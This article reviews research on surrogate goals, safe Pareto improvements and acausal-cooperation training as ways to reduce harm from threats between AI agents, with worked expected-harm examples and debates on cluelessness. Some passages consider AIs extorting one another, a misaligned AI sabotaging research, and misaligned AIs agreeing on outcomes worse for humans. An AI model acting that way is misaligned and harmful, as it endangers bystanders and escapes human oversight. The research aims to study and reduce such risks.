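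When there are several potential targets, their surrogate goals should ideally overlap exactly as much as their original goals do, but Baumann doesn't know how agents could coordinate on this. If a woman's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to thwart one person's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that person, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. If people with different original goals all adopt the same surrogate goal, they may become targets of threats that would otherwise have concerned only others.

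### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios with several versions of a threat in each. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model passes if it gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it would normally give in to the ordinary one.

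The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another fine-tuned the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responded to ordinary ones. The other two split the task into three separate conversations, in which the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten text. One of the two used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting. Because the model did not see the surrogate threat when it responded, it could not refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless.

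Fine-tuning made responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behavior by 1–5%. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, and the simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the models could reason step by step and more than 10% if they couldn't.

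These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers had to adjust the models' starting behavior. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The experiments also tested only the targets of the threats. No threatener had to decide whether the surrogate goal was real or which goal to threaten, so the results do not show that threats would move to the surrogate.

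### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies were. In DiGiovanni's formal version, **p** lists the strategies that all the agents use and *u*ᵢ(**p**) is the resulting payoff to agent *i*. A transformation **f** of their strategies is an SPI for a set of possible strategies **P** if

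*u*ᵢ(**f**(**p**)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(**p**) for every agent *i* and every **p** in **P**.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who have delegates play a game Γ for them. Nobody knows how the delegates will play, so Π stands for any way they might play any game. The people may instead give their delegates a different game, Γˢ, whose outcomes determine what happens in the real one. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if everyone does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ) for every Π that satisfies two assumptions. The assumptions are that delegates never choose an action that is always worse for them than some other action, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

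A surrogate goal is roughly a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if threateners respond to it as intended. The target loses less when a threat fails, and the threatener loses slightly less by carrying it out. It is not exactly an SPI because the threatener's smaller loss might lead it to raise its demands very slightly.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. It uses a "token game", described in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). The players first commit to what they will do for each combination of answers, then privately write down "dare" or "swerve" and reveal their answers together. Each cell gives their payoffs in the original game and then in the token game, with player 1's payoff first.

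| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This raises every payoff below 5 but does not change which gambles a player prefers. For example, a player who believes the other will dare one time in six is indifferent between daring and swerving in both games. A player who thinks the other will back down still has the same reason to dare. The players can therefore agree to use the token game even if each expects to win.

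Player 2 also has an option to concede that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it in the original game, but it makes most of the new payoffs possible. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash with probability 5/12 instead of for certain. If they agreed never to crash, both would dare more often because daring would be safer.

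Players can prevent the crash altogether by selling part of the risk. In a version without the option to concede, they could sell an outsider a contract that pays the outsider 24 if both players write "dare". The players then always choose a safe outcome, and use payments to give each player the payoff set by their written answers. If both wrote "dare", they would still lose as much as in a crash, but as money paid to the outsider. If the outsider expects each player to write "dare" one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3, and the players can share what it sells for. This works only if the players can pay such sums and the outsider cannot influence what they write.

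### Renegotiation after a failed bargain

In a renegotiation SPI, agents make the same demands as before but look for a less destructive outcome if the demands conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B negotiate over which values to give a successor AI. A demands a 50% share for its values, whatever B does. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so without renegotiation B would trigger the device.

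Suppose they instead submit programs to a server, each with the following instructions:

1. If the other agent's program does not renegotiate, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, make the original demand anyway.
3. If the demands conflict, propose that both sides attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
4. If the other program makes the same proposal, carry it out. Otherwise, return to the original strategy.

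A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. These demands conflict, so they fight, but they do so without the device because their proposals match. If A's program did not renegotiate, B would trigger the device as before, so the threat remains effective against anyone who has not agreed to the fallback.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The fallback in this example is still a violent struggle. A better fallback would be to simulate a war and honour the result.

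### When agents would choose to renegotiate

Even when a change would benefit all agents if they all adopted it, each agent may be unwilling to adopt it first. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem in games where each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Each player independently chooses a program that maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, which may be wrong about the other player.

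For example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for the two people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, and then no meeting takes place. If both assistants fall back on slot 3 after such a failure, each person gets 1.

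The researchers proved that a player can always replace a program that doesn't renegotiate with some program that does, without expecting to do worse. If the other program agrees to the same fallback, the player does at least as well as before, and otherwise nothing changes. The result depends on players being certain that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. To conclude that players will renegotiate, the researchers also assume that they do so when they expect the same payoff either way.

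Players might still disagree about the fallback. The researchers propose that each program announce a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. A player can safely include fallbacks that leave its rival no better off than if the rival had given in completely, because these do not reward the rival for holding out. Under similar assumptions about punishment, the researchers proved that players will prefer programs that guarantee each of them at least the "Pareto meet minimum", the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse).

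In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each person. If two AIs can divide a resource in any way, each AI's minimum is what it would get by giving up all of it. The guarantee therefore does little to protect an AI's share, but it rules out any outcome worse than complete surrender. That matters for s-risks because the executed threats that researchers fear most would be far worse for the target than surrender. The researchers also show that the minimum is the most they can guarantee in general, since players with certain beliefs would not agree to anything better.

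The proof covers idealised agents. Real AIs may not commit independently, and may be unable to verify how a rival's program would have responded to a different program. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged a flaw in the program used for the guarantee. It offers the fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on how the rival bargains appears to fix this, but he has not yet confirmed this formally.

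### Higher demands and other objections

An SPI might encourage agents to make higher demands, much as insurance can make people less careful. Suppose each of two AIs thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will settle for 40% of a resource, and a fight would leave both with nothing. Demanding 60% is then worth 36% on average, so each prefers to settle for 40%. Now suppose an SPI would give each AI 20% after a failed bargain. Demanding 60% is then worth 44% on average, so both demand it and end up with 20%. That is better than the fight these demands would otherwise have caused, but without the SPI both AIs would have settled for 40%.

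DiGiovanni describes two conditions that an agent could meet to reassure others. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, the agent makes the same demand it would have made if it had known, before choosing, that the counterpart would not take part. Both conditions also require that the SPI itself not change the demand.

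Suppose the AIs in the example choose their demands at the same time. Neither can respond to whether the other uses the SPI, so both satisfy participation independence. But each demands 60% only because it expects the SPI to soften a failure, and would have settled for 40% if it had known the other would not use the SPI. This violates foreknowledge independence. If one AI turns out not to use the SPI, both lose everything in a fight that would not have happened if neither had planned to use it. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence is enough when combined with the assumptions about punishment. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence also matters, though DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is less clear.

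An agent that commits first may also worry that being willing to renegotiate might suggest it fears a fight, while refusing might make it look tough. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave such signalling for future work. Their assumption about punishment has some justification, because an agent can offer its fallback only to rivals that do not bargain harder against agents using SPIs. But a rival wary of manipulation might ignore the details of the offer and follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not depend on agents committing simultaneously, but says it needs more careful checking.

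Agents may also disagree about which SPI to use, which would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. The minimum payoff proved by DiGiovanni and colleagues partly addresses this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied the problem in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made SPIs available in many more games and increased the benefits, but it also tended to make choosing among SPIs harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

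Oesterheld describes what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI may be better for everyone than the default, in which delegates play the original game, but the default is not the only alternative. The target in the worked example could instead tell its AI to refuse every threat. If threateners foresaw this and made no threats, the target would do better than with a surrogate goal, under which it gives in 60% of the time. In the earlier notation, Γˢ is better than Γ for every Π, but some third game might be better still for one of the players.

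One response is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide how firm to be. If it decides to refuse all threats, any threat that a stubborn threatener carries out should target the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve the same problem by defining safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that improve on any original strategy, including refusal, so that they don't depend on a particular default.

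Vojtěch Kovařík, who has worked with Oesterheld and Conitzer on related problems, objects that the usual framing is unrealistic because it adds a surrogate goal to one encounter and holds everything else fixed. People who expect to have that protection may behave differently long before the encounter. For instance, they might neglect their defences or take up disputes they would otherwise have avoided. Oesterheld agrees that it would be a problem if someone who planned to use surrogate goals in 20 years made many other decisions differently in the meantime. Foreknowledge independence is partly a response to this concern. He also notes that nobody makes sweeping claims about humans using SPIs, and argues that SPIs could matter a lot in some simple, fairly plausible scenarios even if the conditions for using them are rare. Kovařík has since asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs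 should help.

### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

Sufficiently capable AIs might discover and use SPIs without help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but does not consider it overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or people could first make decisions that rule SPIs out.

Some decisions would remove other agents' incentive to go along with an AI's surrogate goal. If the AI commits to its demands before adopting the goal, it may have set them high because it expected any retaliation to fall on something it did not yet care about. If it adopts the goal first, it has something to lose when it chooses its demands, so its counterparts have less reason to suspect that it inflated them. The order matters most if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence. Hasty commitments in a commitment race could lock an AI into setting its demands first.

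Other decisions would make an SPI impossible to carry out. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developers could allow surrogate goals without approval when the AI cannot consult humans. DiGiovanni hopes to compile such scenarios into a checklist for AI developers.

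The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current models would make these mistakes. Some tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments that are incompatible with SPIs, or fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. Others would check whether models can recognize an SPI from a definition, whether they are overconfident about disputed theory, and whether they look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. The researchers intend to start with chats, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and later to more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. They also plan to test whether giving models material about SPIs improves their behavior.

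The agenda proposes these tests and gives one preliminary example. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future AIs. Training models to avoid such failures could also backfire. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, a model becomes so cautious about commitments that it delays ones that would have supported an SPI.

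### Misaligned AIs and distant counterparts

A misaligned AI could have its own reasons to use an SPI, since the method is supposed to leave every party better off by its own standards. DiGiovanni therefore sees no clear incentive for such an AI to sabotage research on SPIs. If it wants to extort an AI that cares about human welfare, it doesn't have to share that concern to prefer a surrogate threat that uses slightly fewer resources and is just as likely to work.

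Surrogate goals prevent the most suffering when the target cares about beings that can suffer. If one paperclip-maximizing AI threatens another, the most effective threat is probably to destroy paperclips, and deflecting it would not prevent any suffering. An aligned AI is a more likely target for threats of mass suffering, and its developers would be in a better position to give it a surrogate goal. If a misaligned AI chose its own surrogate goal, it might pick something that involved suffering because it did not care about suffering. Two misaligned AIs could also agree on a fallback that was better for both of them but worse for humans, because an SPI protects bystanders only if one of the parties cares about them.

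Spite can also make a surrogate goal fail. Suppose Bob is as likely to give in if Alice threatens to burn $490 of her own money as if she threatens to press her $500 button. An Alice who cares only about her own wealth would prefer to threaten to burn the money. But for the mildly spiteful Alice described earlier, pressing the button costs a net $100, so she would prefer the surrogate threat only if it cost her less than that. If she were spiteful enough to gain by pressing the button after a refusal, she would prefer it to any surrogate threat that was costly to carry out. A surrogate goal could still work if she enjoyed frustrating it as much as she enjoyed pressing the button.

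When two agents cannot communicate, a threatener must infer both that its target has a surrogate goal and what that goal is. It could not guess an arbitrary detail such as the diameter of a particular platinum sphere. Baumann suggests that the agents may need a goal that each can expect the other to choose, much as two people who cannot communicate might both go to the Eiffel Tower to meet. Preventing the threatener from wasting its own resources might be such a goal, since it does not depend on any arbitrary detail. But in the worked example, the threatener had to be 99.6% sure that the surrogate goal was real. A distant agent working only from predictions would seldom be that confident, so the target would have to make surrogate threats considerably more attractive, which risks encouraging extortion.

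Renegotiation between distant agents would be difficult for the same reason. They do commit independently, as DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, because neither can observe what the other has done. But they cannot read each other's programs, so each would have to predict the other's original strategy, its fallback, and how it would have treated a counterpart that refused to renegotiate. If either predicted wrongly, it might carry out its original threat while the other kept to the fallback.

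## Whether acausal-cooperation training lowers or raises the risk

Training an AI to cooperate with agents it can never meet would probably change several of its dispositions. The effect on suffering depends on how those changes combine in the expected harm per encounter, T × (1 − Y) × E × H. Here T is the chance of a threat, Y is the chance that the target yields, E is the chance that the threat is carried out if the target refuses, and H is the resulting harm. Total expected harm also depends on the number of encounters in which one agent could threaten another.

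| Possible effect of the training | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The AI treats its own threats as evidence that similar agents make threats | T falls |
| The AI refuses demands, and some threateners foresee this | T and Y fall |
| The AI keeps to policies it chose in advance | E rises, and Y may rise if targets notice |
| The AI treats carrying out a threat as evidence about what similar agents do | E usually falls |
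| The AI predicts distant agents and cares about what they do | The number of encounters rises |
| The AI gives resources to agents that exploit cooperators | T may rise, if they use the resources for extortion |
| The AI adopts surrogate goals or other safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) | H falls |

Nobody has measured how large any of these effects would be in an advanced AI.

### How threats can halve while harm rises

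In the earlier baseline, T is 0.2, Y and E are both 0.5, and the expected harm is 0.05H. Suppose that training halves the chance of a threat, T, to 0.1, but also makes targets firmer, so that Y falls to 0.3, and threateners more committed, so that E rises to 0.9. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 × H, or 0.063H. This is 26% higher than the baseline despite the drop in threats, because targets are 1.4 times as likely to refuse and threateners are 1.8 times as likely to follow through.

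With T at 0.1 and Y at 0.3, the training reduces harm relative to the baseline if E is below about 0.71 and increases it if E is higher. A developer who counted only threats would see the same improvement whether E was 0.6 or 0.9.

The result also depends on which of the parties has had the training:

| Who has been trained | T | Y | E | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05H |
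| Only the threatener | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045H |
| Only the target | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.035H |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.063H |

In this example, a developer who tested a trained model only against untrained ones would find less harm whichever role the trained model played, and would miss the increase in harm when two trained models meet. The table assumes that training the second party does not reduce threats further. If training both brought T below about 0.079, harm would again be below the baseline.

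More encounters can also cancel out a reduction in harm per encounter. If E were 0.6, each encounter between trained agents would carry an expected harm of 0.042H, which is 16% less than the baseline. But if the training also gave the AI 20% more agents to deal with, total harm would be slightly above the baseline.

### The case for training

The main benefit advocates expect is gains from trade for beings across the universe. Nguyen tentatively supports acausal cooperation both for AIs that humans control and for AIs that they do not. Trade would advance human values if humans are in control, and otherwise would benefit distant civilisations, some of which may partly share human values.

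*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, which Nguyen also co-wrote, introduces evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and gives a numerical example. Each of a million agents can either take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million. The deciding agent is one of ten thousand with the same values. Its choice raises the probability that each other agent chooses likewise, by 0.002 for agents with the same values and by 0.001 for the rest. Sharing is then worth about $30 to the agent's values, compared with about $21 for taking the dollar.

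Almost all of the $30 comes from agents with different values. If the agent's influence on each of them were below about 0.0007, roughly a third of its influence on each agent that shares its values, it would do better to take the dollar. The explainer describes the true ratio of the two influences as highly contested. Nguyen thinks it is high enough for cooperation, while DiGiovanni expects agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values.

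Some researchers have guessed at the size of the benefits. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on getting misaligned AIs to treat alien civilisations better. This figure multiplies the work's existing value, so it cannot show whether that value is positive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20% as good as building an aligned one, and perhaps 20% as tractable. He later said that both seemed too low. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which quotes him, also acknowledges that such work might reduce the chance of successful alignment.

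*Acausal safety*, a funding proposal by Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, makes a fuller case for intervening. They want to reduce "spurious" tendencies towards causal decision theory (CDT), which AIs acquire as a side effect of training rather than through careful reasoning. They argue that CDT makes an AI worse at cooperating and easier to exploit.

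Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a problem that illustrates the exploitation. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, and she has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. A buyer who follows causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed, so at least one box seems to have at least a 50% chance of holding $3 and looks worth at least $1.50. But whichever box the buyer takes will hold the money only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than its price. The day before, the same buyer would pay 20 cents not to receive the offer.

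Nguyen and her colleagues consider the work urgent because AIs' early attitudes could become permanent. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will usually want its successors to follow something like CDT, so it may not change theories as it becomes more intelligent. AIs might also persuade people of their views, since most people know little about decision theory. The experimental evidence for this worry is mixed. More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory (EDT), but reinforcement learning can push a model back towards CDT.

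None of this shows that the training would reduce harm from threats. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, called thinking about acausal interactions "sign uncertain", because even real progress might not help. He supported the project anyway, partly because people he trusted spoke well of the team.

In 2024 Nguyen knew of no in-depth report on the case for ECL interventions. She had begun one but set it aside, at least temporarily. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* describes models that include trade, conflict and escalation. In these models, work on cooperation was competitive with work on alignment under a moderately wide range of assumptions, but strong opinions about some inputs could change the result drastically. No published assessment appears to give separate estimates of how acausal-cooperation training would affect making threats, yielding to them and carrying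 them out.

### The case against training

The danger that training will make an AI's threats more credible depends on what developers teach. ECL relies on correlations between decisions, so an AI can practise it without binding itself to punish anyone. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that commitment races make little sense if one considers only ECL. Training an AI in ECL would mainly lower T, whereas training it to stick to policies it chose in advance could raise E a great deal.

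Developers may find it hard to teach an AI acausal cooperation without also teaching it to make and carry out threats. Advocates of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) say that updatelessness strengthens the case for cooperation. They also think agents may need to make some commitments early to get the full benefit, because their influence on others could shrink as they learn more. Updatelessness and early commitments would also make an AI's threats more believable.

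An increase in the number of counterparties is harder to avoid, because the training is partly meant to give the AI more agents to cooperate with. Any agent that can offer the AI something may also be able to threaten it. If agents that reason alike refrained from threatening each other, that would not protect the AI from agents that reason differently.

Less cooperative agents could also exploit a trained AI. Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that someone who tries to help similar agents without knowing what they value is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, Critch's essay on norms among distant civilisations, argues, however, that agents who exploit ECL no longer count as cooperators, so the others owe them nothing. This answers the objection only if cooperators can recognise exploiters. An AI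 that guessed wrongly might give resources to an extortionist, or threaten a cooperator it mistook for an exploiter.

Causal decision theory (CDT) does not protect an AI from exploitation either. In the two-box example, the seller profits because the buyer fails to treat its own choice as evidence. Buhler's sucker makes the opposite error, treating its choice as stronger evidence than it is. Replacing one error with the other might only change who could exploit the AI.

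Developers would also be training models to do something that nobody understands well. Nguyen writes that "we barely begin to understand acausal interactions", and that nobody knows which decision theory is correct or what the full consequences of each would be. She thought the language models of early 2024 were quite bad at decision theory, and she did not expect much of what they learned about it to affect their other behaviour. A model might learn to praise cooperation in an essay and still carry out a threat in a game. Nguyen suggests testing whether changing a model's attitude to decision theory also changes traits such as cooperativeness.

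### Three more cautious approaches

Nguyen puts AIs' competence before their particular views, and would ideally prepare them for difficult philosophical questions in general. A narrower option is to improve their reasoning about decision theory and about when to avoid information. Steering them towards specific views might be a last resort, although it is probably the easiest of the three.

Wei Dai made a similar point in a comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He thinks researchers are unlikely to solve decision theory in time to specify a theory they could trust an AI with, so they should try to make AIs philosophically competent and let them solve it first. Nguyen largely agreed, but added that developers could still look for biases from training, and that people may be more confident about some individual decisions than about any complete theory. Her team has since focused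 on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions with no answer key.

This approach avoids building in a mistaken theory and should make an AI harder to exploit. It does little about execution or counterparties, since a competent AI might discover distant agents and the value of commitment by itself. Nguyen also says it is unclear whether making AIs wiser would help or hurt if humans lost control, which is a serious limitation because Finnveden's proposal is meant for that situation. Finnveden suggests it might be good to prevent early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both the systems and people are more competent.

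The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements has a narrower target: "unambiguously bad" behaviour, such as a model making an irreversible commitment that rules out a less harmful fallback. Researchers can object to such behaviour without deciding between EDT and CDT. If this work succeeds, it would mostly lower H, and in the example with two trained agents, a 21% reduction in H would return expected harm to the baseline.

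Researchers can correct an AI's narrow failures without giving it new counterparties or making its threats more credible. But they can correct only the failures they recognise, and training on a narrow task sometimes changes other traits. This approach also leaves the AI's attitude to distant agents unchanged, so it would not bring most of the benefits that advocates of ECL hope for.

Reducing spite first would lower E to the extent that threateners follow through because they want revenge. If it lowered E from 0.9 to 0.7 in the example, expected harm would fall to 0.049H. But it would not stop an updateless AI from carrying out threats for reasons other than spite. Rivals might also offer worse terms to an AI they knew was less spiteful.

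Developers can try to reduce spite without knowing what else an AI will want, for instance by scoring AIs on their absolute performance. They would also need to make sure later training did not restore it. Lessons in cooperation often include punishing cheats, and *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* proposes testing whether examples of just punishment can teach a model extreme spite. Nguyen gives a cherry-picked example in which GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for Hitler if people could revive him and keep him alive.

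| Approach | More credible execution | More counterparties | Exploitation | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve competence | Could make it worse | Could make it worse | Reduces it | Reduces it, if the AI reasons well |
| Correct narrow failures | Mostly avoids it | Avoids it | Has little effect | Avoids most disputed questions |
| Reduce spite | Reduces it only where the motive is revenge | Avoids it | Could make it slightly worse | Needs a way to tell spite from deterrence |

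Correcting narrow failures and reducing spite therefore look like safer first steps than acausal training. Neither depends on distant agents behaving as theory predicts, and researchers can test both in ordinary bargaining games. Broad training in acausal cooperation could wait until experiments have measured its effect on E.

### Whether the intervention works and whether success is good

*Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) separates two questions about any attempt to improve the long-term future, using a framework DiGiovanni credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention aims to change some target variable, such as how cooperative an AI is towards distant agents. The intervention has outcome robustness if changing the variable in the intended direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it would change the variable in that direction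 without causing other changes that might outweigh the benefit. The argument for either kind of robustness should not be sensitive to factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The training in the two-agent example fails on implementation. Suppose the target variable is how often AIs make threats. Training halves it as intended, but also raises refusals and follow-through enough to outweigh the improvement. DiGiovanni warns that people can easily overlook this kind of failure once they have checked that the target moved in the right direction. Training that changed only a model's statements about decision theory would fail earlier, because it would not move the target at all.

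Acausal training might also lack outcome robustness. Even if it only made an AI more cooperative, the result would depend on who the AI's partners were, what they wanted and whether they made threats themselves. DiGiovanni illustrates how hard outcomes can be to judge by comparing space colonisation by humans with colonisation by misaligned AI. He says it is especially unclear which would be better once the comparison includes alien civilisations and acausal trade.

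Buhler applied the same distinction to reducing the power of sadistic agents. His main worry about implementation is that research on sadism could spread the ideas that encourage it, and he suggests looking for historical evidence of what happened when similar traits became well known. His worry about outcomes is that sadism correlates with s-risks only if everything else stays equal. Real interventions rarely ensure this, and they might worsen some other cause of s-risks unnoticed. Acausal training has both problems. For instance, material that teaches an AI to resist extortion by distant agents also explains how such extortion would work.

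Researchers can settle much of the implementation question with experiments that measure a model's threats, concessions and follow-through before and after training. The outcome question will still depend on theory, because researchers cannot observe how distant civilisations would respond.

### Cluelessness and bracketing

Some philosophers think people are too uncertain about outcomes to say whether an intervention like this would be better than doing nothing, worse, or equally good. They call this cluelessness. An ordinary estimate hides it by using a single number. For example, if someone's best guess for E after training is 0.7, expected harm is 0.049H, and training looks very slightly better than the baseline of 0.05H.

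But perhaps any value of E from 0.5 to 0.9 is reasonable given the evidence, in which case expected harm ranges from 0.035H to 0.063H. A common rule for such cases is to prefer an option only if it does better under every reasonable assumption. This rule gives no grounds to prefer either training the AI or leaving it alone.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* answers a version of this objection aimed at ECL. If the universe is large and acausal influence is real, everything people do, including work on farm animal welfare, has unpredictable effects on distant agents, and ignoring ECL would not remove those effects. The objection therefore applies equally to acausal training and to other attempts to do good, but this reply gives no reason to think that the training helps.

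Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing on the basis of the rest. Clifton's less formal overview, also titled *Bracketing cluelessness*, discusses a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. The donor cannot tell which gift would have better effects over the whole future, because both affect population, economic growth and much else. But the nets clearly do more for the people who need help now, so bracketing favors the nets.

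Bracketing has two main versions. "Bottom-up" bracketing considers each beneficiary separately and ignores those for whom one cannot tell which option is better. "Top-down" bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one can give an overall verdict. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people and animals in the near term over trying to shape the far future. By this reasoning, a donor who was clueless about the effects on distant beings would fund malaria nets over acausal-cooperation training. One commenter on the overview welcomed bracketing as an argument against "very crazy town actions like acausal trade".

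Bracketing is less useful for deciding whether a developer should train an AI this way. Suppose we are confident that training would benefit distant trading partners and harm distant victims of failed threats, but we cannot compare the two effects. Training then looks better if we count the partners and leave out the victims, and worse if we do the reverse. Clifton acknowledges that when different groupings give conflicting answers like this, bracketing may give no more guidance than standard consequentialism.

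He also notes that the answer depends on whether one counts effects by person, by region of space and time or by something else, and that none of these is fully satisfactory. He adds that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, and that it does not yet have a good account of decisions made over time, including when to gather information. One commenter worries that people who bracket would stop learning about the high-stakes questions they had set aside. If so, they might never fund the experiments that could reveal how training affects E.

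The debate was still unresolved in August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a contest for critiques of the cluelessness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the contest drew 76 essays but did not significantly change the minds of the judges, Andreas Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. Clifton and DiGiovanni both doubted that the best-justified forms of bracketing would give practical guidance.

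Elliott Thornley argues that even people who are clueless about which option is best can rule some options out. Suppose partial training would produce harm of 0.045H if E is low and 0.058H if E is high. Tossing a coin between full training and no training would produce average harm of 0.0425H and 0.0565H, which is lower in both cases, so nobody should choose partial training. This still leaves the choice between full training and none. Clifton objects that being best under one set of assumptions is a very weak reason to choose an option that may look terrible under another.

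Magnus Vinding proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Here, training has a midpoint of 0.049H and a half-width of 0.014H, while the baseline is exactly 0.05H. The score in favour of training is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.014, or about 0.07, which is a very weak preference. If E could be no higher than 0.75, the score would be about 0.71. The strength of the preference thus depends almost entirely on the upper limit chosen for E, and Clifton's main concern is that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy.

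### How the weight given to suffering changes the verdict

People who agree on every probability could still disagree about the training, because it might increase both trade and suffering. Suppose an executed threat does 100 units of harm and training brings 5 units of benefit per encounter through trade. Let *w* be the number of units of benefit needed to make up for one unit of suffering. In the example with two trained agents, harm rises by 0.013 × 100, or 1.3 units, so the training is worthwhile if 5 is greater than 1.3*w*, which is true when *w* is below about 3.8. If E is only 0.6, harm falls by 0.8 units.

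| Value of *w* | Net value of training if E is 0.9 | Net value of training if E is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.7 | +5.8 |
| 5 | −1.5 | +9 |
| 100 | −125 | +85 |

If E is below 0.71, people who focus on preventing suffering and people who focus on creating a flourishing future both have reason to support the training. They disagree only if E is higher. An experiment that measured E could therefore resolve more of the dispute than further argument about ethics.

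Someone who gives suffering a lot of weight might prefer an AI that never deals with distant agents. Even with E at 0.6, each encounter brings 5 units of benefit and 4.2 units of expected suffering, so avoiding encounters is better if *w* is above about 1.2. This assumes developers could keep a capable AI from thinking about such agents, which may not be possible.

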